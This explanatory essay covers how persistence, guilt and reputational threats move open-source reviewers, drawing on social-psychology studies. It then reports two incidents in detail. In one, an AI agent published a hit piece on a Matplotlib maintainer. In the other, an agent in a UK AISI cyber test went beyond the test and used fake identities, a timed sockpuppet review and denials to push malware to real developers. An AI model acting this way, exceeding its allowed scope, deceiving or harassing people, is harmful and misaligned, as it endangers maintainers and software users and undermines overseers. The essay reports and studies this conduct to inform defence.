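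Given those limits, pressure looks merely helpful, and probably only in some circumstances. The two outsiders who became maintainers, at event-stream and XZ, each dealt with someone who could no longer keep up with his unpaid work and could expect relief from saying yes. F-Droid's maintainers were overstretched too, but merging an unfinished change would have given them more work. At OpenJS, a council was deciding on a project's behalf. This suggests that an attacker gains more from offering help to an exhausted maintainer than from being unpleasant, and that pressure works mainly by making the offer more tempting or the decision quicker. But two successes are weak evidence for this, and many exhausted maintainers accept help from strangers who turn out to be honest.

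## Why do persistence, guilt and threats move a reviewer?

A reviewer who doubts a change may still have a reason to approve it, because refusing has a cost too. A simple rule describes the trade-off. Let p be the chance, in the reviewer's opinion, that approval does harm. Let L be the loss the reviewer would feel if it did, and c the cost of refusing once more. The reviewer keeps refusing as long as

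p × L > c

Suppose a maintainer thinks a change has a 1% chance of being harmful, and that the resulting repair work, embarrassment and regret would be as bad as losing 100 hours. The expected loss from approving the change is then one hour, so the maintainer will keep refusing only as long as that seems less bad than losing an hour.

Deception lowers p by making the change look safer than it is, while pressure raises c, the cost of refusing. That cost includes the consequences of a refusal, so a maintainer who spends ten minutes on each message and expects seven more after refusing would lose 70 minutes. Time already spent on earlier messages doesn't count, because approving the change won't recover it.

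| Situation | p | p × L, with L at 100 hours | c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 1% | 1 hour | 10 minutes | Refuse |
| Seven more messages expected | 1% | 1 hour | 70 minutes | Approve |
| Seven more expected, and the maintainer gets suspicious | 3% | 3 hours | 70 minutes | Refuse |
| One request, with a well-hidden flaw | 0.1% | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | Approve |

L is only the reviewer's own loss, which can be a tiny share of the total. If a bad release would waste a million hours of a library's users' time, a 1% chance of it is an expected loss of 10,000 hours. A maintainer who would feel only 100 of the million hours has an expected loss of one hour, and so might still approve the change to save 70 minutes. Conscientious people probably feel more of the users' loss, which helps them hold out, but they also feel worse about refusing.

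Nobody does this calculation in practice, and it leaves out any good the change might do. It's still useful for interpreting the experiments, because some change the downsides of saying no and others change what people believe.

### The awkwardness of saying no

*Underestimating Our Influence over Others' Unethical Behavior and Decisions* (Bohns, Roghanizad and Xu, 2013) describes an experiment in which students asked others on campus to write the word "pickle" in pen in what looked like a library book. The students expected to approach 10.7 people on average before three agreed, but they needed only 4.7, so nearly two in three people said yes. Some people worried about getting into trouble or called it vandalism, so at least some could see that the request was improper. When students instead asked people to sign a false confirmation that they had heard about a new course, they needed to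 ask about 4.4 people to get three signatures.

Bohns and her co-authors think people agree because refusing is uncomfortable. Their third experiment comes closest to measuring c. They asked people online to imagine situations such as sitting at a colleague's computer with her private messages open, and to rate from 1 to 7 how comfortable they would feel doing the right thing. The average was 5.65 when nobody else in the story said anything, and 4.75 when a companion suggested doing the wrong thing. Other participants imagined being the companion, and their ratings of the other person's comfort hardly depended on whether they had made the suggestion. An honest user who complains to a maintainer may likewise not realize how hard the message is to refuse.

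People also misjudge how they themselves would respond. In *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024), 27% of people who imagined being asked to permit a search said they would allow it, but 92% of those actually asked did. A maintainer's confidence that they would never give in is therefore weak evidence that they wouldn't.

A small bribe seems to make no difference. *For a Dollar, Would You…?* (Bohns, Newark and Xu, 2016) repeated the library-book request, and students had to ask about six people to get three to agree, whether or not they offered a dollar. This fits the idea that people agreed mostly to get out of an awkward moment, although a dollar is a weak test. Dominic Tarr gave away his packages partly for a similar reason.

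Almost all of this research took place face to face, but maintainers are usually pressured in writing. In *Ask in Person*, Roghanizad and Bohns (2016) had 45 students each ask ten others to fill in a questionnaire. About seven in ten agreed when asked in person, compared with about one in fifty (an average of 0.21 out of ten) when asked by e-mail.

That comparison exaggerates how much distance protects a maintainer, because many of the e-mails may have gone unread. A second experiment avoids part of this problem by including only people who had already agreed to fill in a short questionnaire for a dollar. They then received a request, in person or by e-mail, to proofread a document without pay. About 78% of those asked in person agreed, compared with 35% of those asked by e-mail, though the second figure is based on only the 44 people, out of 210 e-mailed, who completed the questionnaire.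 Those asked by e-mail trusted the requester much less but found refusing only slightly less uncomfortable. In the terms of the rule, putting a request in writing seems to raise p more than it lowers c.

A stranger complaining on a mailing list starts with that disadvantage, but someone like Jia Tan, who had been sending useful work for months, mostly doesn't. The requests in these experiments were also polite, and nobody accused the targets of neglecting their duty, so it is unclear how much a deliberate guilt trip adds.

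### Asking again

Newark, Flynn and Bohns (2014), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, tested how people respond to a second request after refusing a first. Nineteen students each asked 15 strangers walking towards a post office to fill in a questionnaire, and 33% agreed. The students then asked everyone to post a letter, which people in an earlier survey had rated as about the same size of favour. Of those who had refused the questionnaire, 43% agreed to post the letter, compared with the 18% the students had predicted.

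This shows that people can agree to a second request after refusing the first, but not that refusing made them more willing. The study had no comparison group that was asked only to post the letter, and strangers already heading for a post office may have preferred that to answering questions. The second request also came seconds after the first. In an older field experiment, people who had refused a large favour were more likely to agree to a smaller one straight away, but after seven to ten days they tended to refuse again. Gaps of that length are common in a pressure campaign.

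A well-known sales technique is to make a large request and then retreat to a smaller one. A maintainer might face a demand for full control, followed by an offer to just help with releases. The University at Buffalo (2012) reported on a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) which found that the technique is good at getting people to agree to help, but often not at getting them to follow through. A maintainer may therefore be easier to pressure into promising access than into granting it. But merging a change takes one click, which leaves little time to reconsider.

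The best evidence on repeating the *same* request to experts comes from Microsoft. *Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that finds overdue pull requests, works out whether the author or a reviewer is holding each one up, and reminds that person. In a randomised trial across 147 projects, reminders cut the average lifetime of overdue pull requests by about 60%. Developers rated 73% of the reminders positively.

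So a single automated message can change what busy professionals do next. But these messages came from their own employer's system, concerned colleagues' work, and reminded people of something they might have forgotten. A seventh complaint from a stranger isn't useful in that way, so it may not have the same effect. The trial also measured how fast pull requests closed, which doesn't show whether reviewers became less careful, since a reviewer can close one by rejecting it.

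### Does deciding wear people out?

A popular explanation for why persistence works is *decision fatigue*, the idea that making decisions uses up mental energy and so makes later ones worse. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* traces the idea to the psychologist Roy Baumeister's theory that self-control draws on a limited supply. The most famous evidence is Danziger and colleagues' study of Israeli parole decisions, which found that prisoners were much more likely to get parole early in the day and again after the judges had eaten.

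The theory has not held up well. Groups of laboratories that later worked together to reproduce the basic effect behind it found little or no effect. The parole study has also drawn a lot of criticism, mainly that its effect was probably too large to be right. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that one follow-up found a weaker effect and that later studies of judges point in both directions. It also warns that in many such studies somebody chose the order of the cases in advance. If harder cases tend to come later, the results can look like fatigue even when nobody is tired.

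Andersson and colleagues ran a stricter test at a Swedish medical advice line, where calls reach nurses in an essentially random order. They fixed their hypotheses and methods before seeing the data, which covered 231,076 calls to 174 nurses. They compared early-afternoon calls taken by nurses who had been working for about six and a half hours with calls taken by nurses who had just started. If fatigue affected decisions, the tired nurses should have given their usual answers more often or, to be safe, rated cases as more urgent. The data showed no sign of either, and neither did a comparison of calls before and after breaks.

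Some evidence does support decision fatigue. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including one on more than 600,000 forecasts by financial analysts, also experts, whose accuracy fell as they issued more forecasts in a day. But Andersson and colleagues set out their methods in advance, which few studies in this field do, so the Swedish result probably deserves more weight than any one study in the review.

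Even if decision fatigue is real, it might not help an attacker. Tired judges supposedly fell back on the safe option of keeping a prisoner in jail, and a tired maintainer's safe option is to leave the code alone. Other studies found that doctors prescribed more antibiotics later in their shifts, perhaps because giving patients what they want ends the appointment sooner. Fatigue would then push people towards whichever answer takes less effort. A campaign that answers every refusal with another argument makes approval the easier answer, but in that case the extra effort of refusing explains the result without any theory about mental energy. Studies of login prompts and security alerts more directly test the separate question of whether a long run of approval requests makes people careless.

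### One voice or many

Repetition can also make it seem that more people are asking. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, gave 177 students comments from an invented discussion among New Jersey homeowners about preserving open land. Some students read three supportive comments from three people, some read the same three comments from one person, and some read a single comment. They then estimated what share of the state's homeowners supported the idea. The average estimates were 72%, 66% and 57%, respectively.

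One person repeating himself therefore had about 60% of the effect of two extra supporters. The result held among the 137 students who correctly remembered the number of speakers, so it didn't depend on losing track of who had spoken. An attacker may therefore get part of the benefit of multiple sockpuppets from one persistent account, such as Jigar Kumar's at XZ.

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched another in length after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated this with 210 people in Switzerland. Each sat with five actors, who answered wrongly in six rounds out of ten. Participants went along with the wrong answer 33% of the time, close to Asch's result, and 25% of the time when they earned money for being right. On political questions, they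 conformed 38% of the time.

A reviewer has more at stake than someone judging lines, but that may not make the reviewer more independent when the judgement is difficult. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment by Baron and colleagues in which 90 people tried to identify someone they had seen, alongside two actors who gave wrong answers. A cash prize for accuracy halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. The study was small, and other experiments with rewards have had conflicting results. The finding still makes sense, because people who badly want to be right and can't tell what the answer is have good reason to look at what others think. Reviewers of complicated changes are often in that position.

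In that situation a crowd lowers p instead of raising c, but only if it vouches for the change. The XZ complainers demanded faster merging and a new maintainer, which gives a reviewer no evidence about whether a piece of code is safe. Fake users who report that a new version works well for them would be closer to Asch's actors.

Projects would probably find it hard to pick reviewers who resist crowds. Franzen and Mader tested whether conformity was linked to intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and five broad personality traits, and found a convincing link only with openness to new experience.

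None of this research directly tests a threat to someone's reputation. Asch's participants risked looking odd in front of strangers for a few minutes, while a maintainer may worry about what an employer will find online in five years. Bohns and her co-authors mention a case with higher stakes, which the *New York Times* reported in 2008. The mortgage lender Countrywide complained that the rating agency Moody's had been too tough on some of its securities. Moody's changed the rating the next day, although no significant new information had emerged. The raters' expertise evidently didn't prevent this. But companies in Countrywide's position pay for their ratings and can take their business elsewhere, and few people who complain to a volunteer have that leverage.

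### What happens to hostile requests

Maintainers get plenty of real hostility, so there is some evidence of how they respond to it. In *Nip it in the Bud* (2023), an interview study of moderation in open-source projects, one maintainer estimated that questions and feature requests took up 80% to 90% of the time. Another said, "If you ignore people they get more mad". A third worried that entitled comments encourage other users to behave the same way. For these maintainers, refusing a request can mean dealing with more hostility as well as writing a reply.

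The hostility also tends to reach the people with the least time to handle it. *The Landscape of Toxicity* (2025), a large study of GitHub, found more toxic comments where pull requests were delayed and fewer where projects fixed more of their bugs. This is only a correlation, but slow responses are an obvious reason for users to get angry. A volunteer who falls behind can get more complaints and have less time to deal with them, as Lasse Collin did.

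However, rudeness doesn't seem to get people what they want. Imran and Sarker (2025), in *Silent Is Not Actually Silent*, read 81 bug reports with toxic comments from popular GitHub projects. Maintainers resolved 45% of the bugs overall, but only about a third of those where the comments involved insults, vulgarity or entitlement. In 24 threads, the first toxic comment led to more, and only six of those threads ended with the problem solved. About 29% of the toxic reports had a linked pull request, compared with 36% and 40% of bug reports in two earlier studies.

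Imran and Sarker conclude that toxicity makes bugs less likely to get fixed. That may be true, but a bug that nobody can fix also makes people angry, which would produce similar numbers. The hostile users also wanted maintainers to do more work, so giving up and ignoring them saved time. An attacker who submits a finished change or offers to take over is asking for something that would reduce the maintainer's workload, so hostility could work for the attacker even if it fails for those users.

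In one of the threads, the user immediately rejected a workaround that a project member offered, complaining of "sloppiness and incompetence". Rejecting a reasonable workaround is therefore not a reliable sign of an attacker.

Pressure is most likely to backfire when it draws attention to the person applying it. A maintainer who wonders why a stranger cares so much about one small change may check the account's history, ask a colleague, or read the code again. The Node.js maintainer who found his fake business contacts "oddly persistent" reacted in roughly this way. A little suspicion is enough for pressure to backfire, since raising p from 1% to 3% in the table's third row more than offsets the extra messages. Dennis Ens's sympathetic e-mail was probably better pressure than Kumar's insults because it made refusing feel unkind without giving Collin an obvious reason to distrust the sender.

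Expert reviewers should be better at noticing pressure than the students in the library-book experiment. They refuse changes routinely and can usually wait a day before answering. But they also deal with some of the same contributors for years, often in public, and a refusal can damage a working relationship they value, a risk that was absent from the experiments with strangers.

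## What happened when an AI agent attacked a Matplotlib maintainer's reputation?

In February 2026, an AI agent attacked Scott Shambaugh's reputation after he turned down its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs that people download about 130 million times a month. He described what happened in four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, starting with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The three follow-ups have the same title with different subtitles.

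The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computer and leave it to work unattended. OpenClaw was only weeks old at the time. A text file called SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, and both the owner and the agent can edit it.

### A small speed-up

Shambaugh had found the improvement himself. In a few places, Matplotlib combined columns of numbers with a slow function when a faster one could do the same job. He wrote this up as a public issue, with the solution and timings, which took longer than making the change would have. He did so because the project reserves some easy tasks, labelled "good first issue", for newcomers who want to learn how to contribute.

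The agent took the task. In *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), it wrote that it had found three places where the swap was safe and had cut the time for the operation from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds (millionths of a second), a saving of 36%. The code was not malicious, and the worst likely result of merging it was a speed-up that didn't appear on every computer.

Shambaugh closed the pull request on 11 February. *WTF*, Mossdorf's report for the German technology site heise, quotes Shambaugh's explanation that the contributor was an OpenClaw agent, according to its website, and that "this issue is intended for human contributors".

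Matplotlib also required all new code to have a human in the loop who could demonstrate an understanding of the changes, as Shambaugh described the rule that week. The maintainers had adopted it because coding agents were producing a surge of poor contributions that volunteers had to review. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* is now more explicit. Contributors may use AI to understand the existing code or to get ideas, but they must fully understand whatever they submit. Agents may not open pull requests or comment. The maintainers also close AI-generated pull requests for good first issues, because they want those tasks to attract people who might keep contributing.

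So Shambaugh had two reasons to close the pull request. Neither was about the quality of the code, and the agent based its complaint on that.

### The article and the apology

The agent replied with an article of about 1,100 words on its own website, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent later wrote that only two hours had passed between submitting the code and being in a public fight.

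To write the article, the agent looked through Shambaugh's contributions and found at least seven performance improvements that Matplotlib had merged. One of them saved 25%, and the agent contrasted it with its own rejected change, which saved 36%. It called him a hypocrite and claimed he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". Shambaugh says it also searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact.

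The comparison of percentages was weak evidence of hypocrisy. A percentage doesn't show how much an improvement matters, since that also depends on how long the operation takes and how often people use it. The idea behind the 36% improvement was also Shambaugh's own, and he had published it for someone else to implement.

The agent then posted a link to the article on the closed pull request. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the comment, which ended, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

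Another maintainer explained on the pull request why the project reserves some tasks for newcomers. Shambaugh added a long reply, written partly for other agents that might read the page. He called the article a "wholly inappropriate response" and said such personal attacks would normally lead to an immediate ban. He said he would hold off because the situation was so new. He wrote that a contributor who disagreed with a decision could start by asking for an explanation.

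Within about a day the agent apologised on the pull request and in a post titled "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned", but it left the original article online. It wrote that it had "crossed a line". It said that in future it would read a project's guidelines more carefully and write about the work instead of the people.

### Which kinds of pressure did the agent use?

| What the agent did | Main form of pressure | How far it went |
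|---|---|---|
| Told Shambaugh that his prejudice was hurting Matplotlib | Guilt | Posted on the pull request |
| Argued that he was "better than this" | Guilt | Published in the article |
| Accused him by name of hypocrisy and insecurity | Reputational | Published without warning and linked on the pull request |
| Planned to watch his response and perhaps appeal to other maintainers | Persistence | Listed as next steps, then apologised |

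The agent argued, "Judge the code, not the coder," a position that many programmers hold. It also speculated about Shambaugh's insecurity, which had no bearing on whether Matplotlib should merge the change.

The reputational attack differs from the threat to publish on Friday imagined at the start, because the agent published first. It never offered to take the article down if Shambaugh merged the code, so the attack gave him little reason to change his mind. Only the prospect of further attacks could deter him from refusing again. He had some reason to expect them, since the agent's public list of next steps included documenting "future incidents".

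The attack might work better on other maintainers, who can see what happened to Shambaugh and may hesitate before closing an agent's pull request. *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers* (Larson, 2026) treats the incident as a new type of harassment and points out that Shambaugh was only following his project's published policy.

### Why it failed

Matplotlib didn't merge the change. After further discussion, the maintainers decided the speed-up was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth the effort. Shambaugh says in the second post of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that they wouldn't have merged the code anyway. They reached that conclusion after the closure, so it wasn't his original reason. One reader commented that a human beginner who had done the task would also have been annoyed to learn that the code wouldn't have been merged, which seems fair.

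Shambaugh had several advantages over most targets. He already knew that the author was an agent. He told an interviewer in Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that he was never afraid, because he knew there wasn't an unhinged person behind the rant. In his third post, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he adds that he had experimented with coding agents and that his personal details had already been removed from data brokers' databases. He was also able to spend hours that same day writing a public reply. His project had a written rule, and a colleague defended the decision in public. Lasse Collin had little of this support at XZ Utils.

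About a week later, Shambaugh wrote in an online discussion that the situation had completely upended his life, although he didn't expect lasting damage. In his first post, which the AI Incident Database reprinted as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he called the attack "ineffectual" but predicted that it would work today "against the right person". That's plausible, particularly if the target is a maintainer who works alone or has something to hide, but this failed attempt doesn't demonstrate it.

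### Readers who took the agent's side

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet supported the agent. Support generally appeared where people had linked directly to the agent's blog, and less where readers started from his own post or the full discussion on GitHub. His estimate covers only the comments he happened to see, so it is weak evidence of public opinion as a whole, but the pattern suggests that many readers accepted whichever account they read first.

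Some of the agent's supporters asked why Shambaugh hadn't just merged the code if it was good. The answer was the purpose of a good first issue, which the agent's article left out and readers would have had to look through the pull request to find. Shambaugh points out that checking every such claim takes far more work than inventing it.

In that second post he calls the article effective because it persuaded a fair number of strangers. His earlier description, "ineffectual", referred to its failure to change the maintainers' decision.

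The technology site Ars Technica then published a story about the attack with quotations from Shambaugh that he had never written. His blog blocks AI programs from reading it, and he guessed that a reporter had asked a chatbot for quotes, which it invented when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica withdrew the story and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes, and its senior AI reporter apologised. The site said that the story "did not meet our standards", which some readers took to mean that the attack hadn't happened as described. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong.

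A smaller error illustrates another of his worries, about how an AI system would interpret the episode if an employer asked it about him. *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, an entry in Longterm Wiki's database on AI safety, wrongly summarises the agent's apology as a personal post about someone learning to live with Matplotlib's design. It rates the apology 5 out of 100 for importance and says it has no relevance to AI safety. The summary's writer, whether human or AI, seems to have guessed from the title.

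### How much did the operator do?

The agent's operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously in mid-February, six days after the article. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software.

Shambaugh's fourth post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, quotes the agent's operator at length. The agent's job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests. The operator also told it to check GitHub on a schedule and blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

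The operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh or reading the article before it appeared. When the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator said only "you should act more professional". One line of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but a "not" is probably missing, given the surrounding denials. The operator apologized in case the experiment had "personally harmed" Shambaugh.

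The operator also shared the SOUL.md file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions included having strong opinions and not being an asshole, along with the line "Don't stand down." Nothing in the file called for attacks on people, and Shambaugh found no sign of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety training. The operator couldn't say when "Don't stand down" or a line about championing free speech had entered the file. The agent may have added them after spending time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Other lines look human-written, such as the misspelled one that begins "Your a".

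Shambaugh also studied the agent's activity on GitHub. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the article eight hours in. It produced posts of around 1,000 words faster than a person could have researched and written them. The agent's style was typical of AI text, while the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe.

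From this evidence, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without the operator's instructions or approval. He gave a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent or prompting a chatbot by hand.

The 59 hours are good evidence that nobody did everything by hand, but much weaker evidence that no operator stepped in once, because a single sentence would have been enough to start the attack. Shambaugh accepts in the interview that someone could have steered the agent part of the time. Willison thinks an OpenClaw agent might do this on its own, but notes that it would be trivial to prompt one into it.

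The other clues are mixed. The agent made no further attacks, whereas a troll would probably have wanted more. In a later comment, the agent wrote that its operator's guidance came only after the incident, but Shambaugh gives this little weight because the agent also seemed to say that it had deployed itself. The operator had an obvious reason to play down their part, and no outsider can check their statement against a record of the messages they sent. Somebody also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story going viral. This could have given the operator a motive, although Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists. His 75% estimate is reasonable, but it depends quite heavily on believing an anonymous person's account.

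### Who was responsible?

On the pull request, Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct, however much they supervised it. The agent disputed this in its later comment, asking what an operator could do to correct an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. The operator could easily have asked to approve posts before they went online, or switched the agent off. They protected their own data by running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with separate accounts, but took no similar care over what it published about other people. They left it running for six days after the article, and it stopped posting on GitHub only after they came forward and Shambaugh asked them to shut it down.

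Shambaugh argues that exactly how autonomously the agent acted matters little to the public, because either operators can use agents to harass people with little effort or agents can start harassing people unprompted. One of his readers objected that treating the two as equivalent lets people pass off deliberate harassment as a malfunction. The reader has a point. The target suffers the same harm either way, but liability would deter an operator who planned an attack more than one who never imagined that their agent would attack anyone.

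### Coercion by an AI, or a careless operator's blog post?

Shambaugh called the incident an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper", meaning that an AI had tried to bully its way into software. He compared it to experiments at the AI company Anthropic in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. His interpretation explains why the agent singled out the person who had closed its pull request, searched his history for something to use against him, and made sure he saw the result. It also fits the agent's own notes, in which the agent called the article a "counterattack" and listed "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons.

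On a less dramatic reading, a careless operator let a language model with an aggressive personality publish whatever it wrote. The agent had standing orders to blog about its work and answer comments without asking, so it could have posted angrily after a rejection without planning to control anyone. People have long written furious posts about rejected open-source contributions, and a model trained on internet text has plenty of them to imitate. Carelessness also explains facts that are hard to square with coercion. The agent attached no condition to the article and gave up within about a day, possibly because the operator had told it to act more professionally. The article stayed up after the apology, as one might expect if nobody was paying much attention.

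These readings are partly compatible, because one concerns what the agent did to Shambaugh and the other concerns why. The article put pressure on a reviewer after he refused the agent, whether the agent was following a strategy or playing an aggrieved programmer. But "coercion" is too strong a word, because Shambaugh was free to ignore the attack, and it wasn't blackmail, because he couldn't have prevented the article by giving the agent what it wanted. Carelessness is the better explanation for the article if the operator's account is broadly true. If the operator secretly ordered the attack, it was ordinary harassment by a person who had an agent write the article.

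## What did an AI agent do to get malicious code approved during a British test?

In July 2026, five months after the Matplotlib agent submitted its harmless code, another AI agent tried to get malware into an open-source project and invented several people to help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the agent's hacking skills at the time, but nobody had told the agent to contact a maintainer.

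### The test

AISI measures hacking skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the July exercise ran seven models 122 times in total to compare an existing range with a new one. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the filters that AI developers use to block hacking. It did both deliberately, to see the most that the models could do.

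AISI later found 19 occasions between 25 and 28 July when an agent went beyond the test and acted on the live internet. Nearly all involved Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

| Model | Runs | Runs that went beyond the test | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
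| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The figure of nine runs comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and it fits AISI's totals.

Most of the 19 were part of one agent's long effort to get code into a single project. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. So nine runs out of 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this, even in the same test.

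### Who wrote to whom

Mythos 5 turned to outside projects after its attempts within the rules had failed. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the agent noticed a machine in the test network contacting GitHub and searched for the project the machine might be downloading. It chose myNetwork, whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It made this mistake partly because the developer's e-mail domain also appeared in the test network's records, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*.

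A diagram in AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) transcribes, is the best first-hand record of what happened next and covers 34.5 hours. The agent opened a pull request, claimed that it fixed a crash, and wrote that it had done "a quick self-review" and thought the change was ready to merge. It e-mailed both maintainers under invented names and included malicious files in some of the e-mails. It also posted a fake bot message to tell other AI agents that the pull request already had approval and only needed to be merged.

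Then a stranger, 24-year-old University of Texas at Dallas student Sinan Can Demir, warned publicly on the pull request that it contained malware. The agent denied this, edited the code to look harmless, and kept insisting that the maintainer should merge it. At one point it claimed that the suspicious part was left over from private testing.

The agent also used a second account, which posed as an ordinary myNetwork user and claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware. AISI's summary of the agent's reasoning shows that the agent planned to post the review a few minutes after its own denial, so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification". The agent later considered adopting another identity.

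The agent's reply "I don't think your warning is fair" was almost certainly to Demir, who had no authority over the project. In AISI's diagram, the public warning comes from someone labelled PERSON_C, whom SC Media identifies as Demir. Constantin, however, reports that the agent was replying to a maintainer.

| Message | Written as | Addressed to | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls to merge the change | First account | The maintainer | Persistence |
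| E-mails, some with malicious files | Invented people | Both maintainers | Deception |
| Notice that the change had approval | A fake bot | Other AI agents | Deception |
| Denial that the code was malicious | First account | Demir, with the maintainer able to read it | Deception |
| Complaint that the warning was unfair | Probably the first account | Almost certainly Demir | Guilt |
| False review | Second account | Demir and the maintainer | Deception |

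The fake accounts mostly used deception, although AISI (2026) describes them as a way of "pressuring" the maintainer. The false review made the code look safer, whereas Jigar Kumar's complaints at XZ Utils only made refusing more unpleasant. The repeated calls to merge and the complaint about fairness were mild pressure. The agent doesn't seem to have threatened anyone's reputation or accused the maintainer of neglecting the project.

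The complaint's target is interesting because maintainers often rely on other people to notice problems. An attacker who can embarrass one of those people into withdrawing a warning doesn't have to argue with the maintainer.

### How a student and the maintainer stopped it

The false review nearly persuaded Demir. According to SC Media, he told Reuters that he hadn't realized he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his conclusion when both accounts contradicted him. But unlike the participants in Asch's conformity experiments, he could run a test. He opened the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious.

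AISI's diagram shows that a wary user tested malicious code from another of the agent's posts, and that the agent briefly had access to that user's test environment. The user may well have been Demir, who had also found that post while investigating the pull request. If the user had run the code on an ordinary computer instead of in an isolated environment, the agent could have gained access to their files.

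The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons and confirmed that it contained malware. AISI's August account credits the maintainer with catching the code and separately mentions a member of the public who tested it. The maintainer might have spotted the malware without help, but the public record is unclear. An outside warning was lucky for a project this small, since some of its releases had only two or three downloads.

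AISI discovered this only on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. It stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no real-time monitoring of the agents' actions, which might have blocked the messages before anyone received them. It admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

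AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users involved. It also paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

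### How much did the test itself cause?

A mistake in the instructions explains only part of this behaviour. AISI gave some agents on the harder range the prompt for the easier one, which wrongly put the intended route to the data off limits. Constantin reports that Anthropic thinks this made the challenge very difficult, if not impossible, to solve within the rules. AISI agrees that near-impossible tasks probably push models towards breaking rules, but it also found the behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

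AISI also hadn't told the agents to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people, saying that such instructions hadn't previously seemed necessary for models with safety training. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. That's a fair criticism of the set-up, but internet access explains only how the agent could reach a maintainer, not why it invented a satisfied user and timed the review to look independent.

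In *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, Liu and Gold quote AISI as saying that it had never before seen deception "of this severity" aimed at a real person, unprompted, in the real world. The evidence is mostly a single run in an unusual test. It shows that a model can come up with such a campaign on its own, but gives little indication of how often one would during ordinary work.

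Some weak evidence suggests that it is rare. In September, Anthropic assessed four other incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during hacking tests because of a configuration error. It searched past transcripts, including 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. But Claude reviewed the transcripts, and it may have missed cases where a model's reasoning made an attack sound legitimate.

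### Rerunning the attack

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. They had shared transcripts and discussed their findings as they worked.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's experiments. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary to avoid running out of space. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns. Another language model simulated the responses of GitHub and everything else the agent interacted with, so nothing reached the real internet.

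The original summary used the word "personas" for real people, which could have misled the model, so the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In separate trials with the same summaries, they stopped the task and asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person and whether continuing was within the rules.

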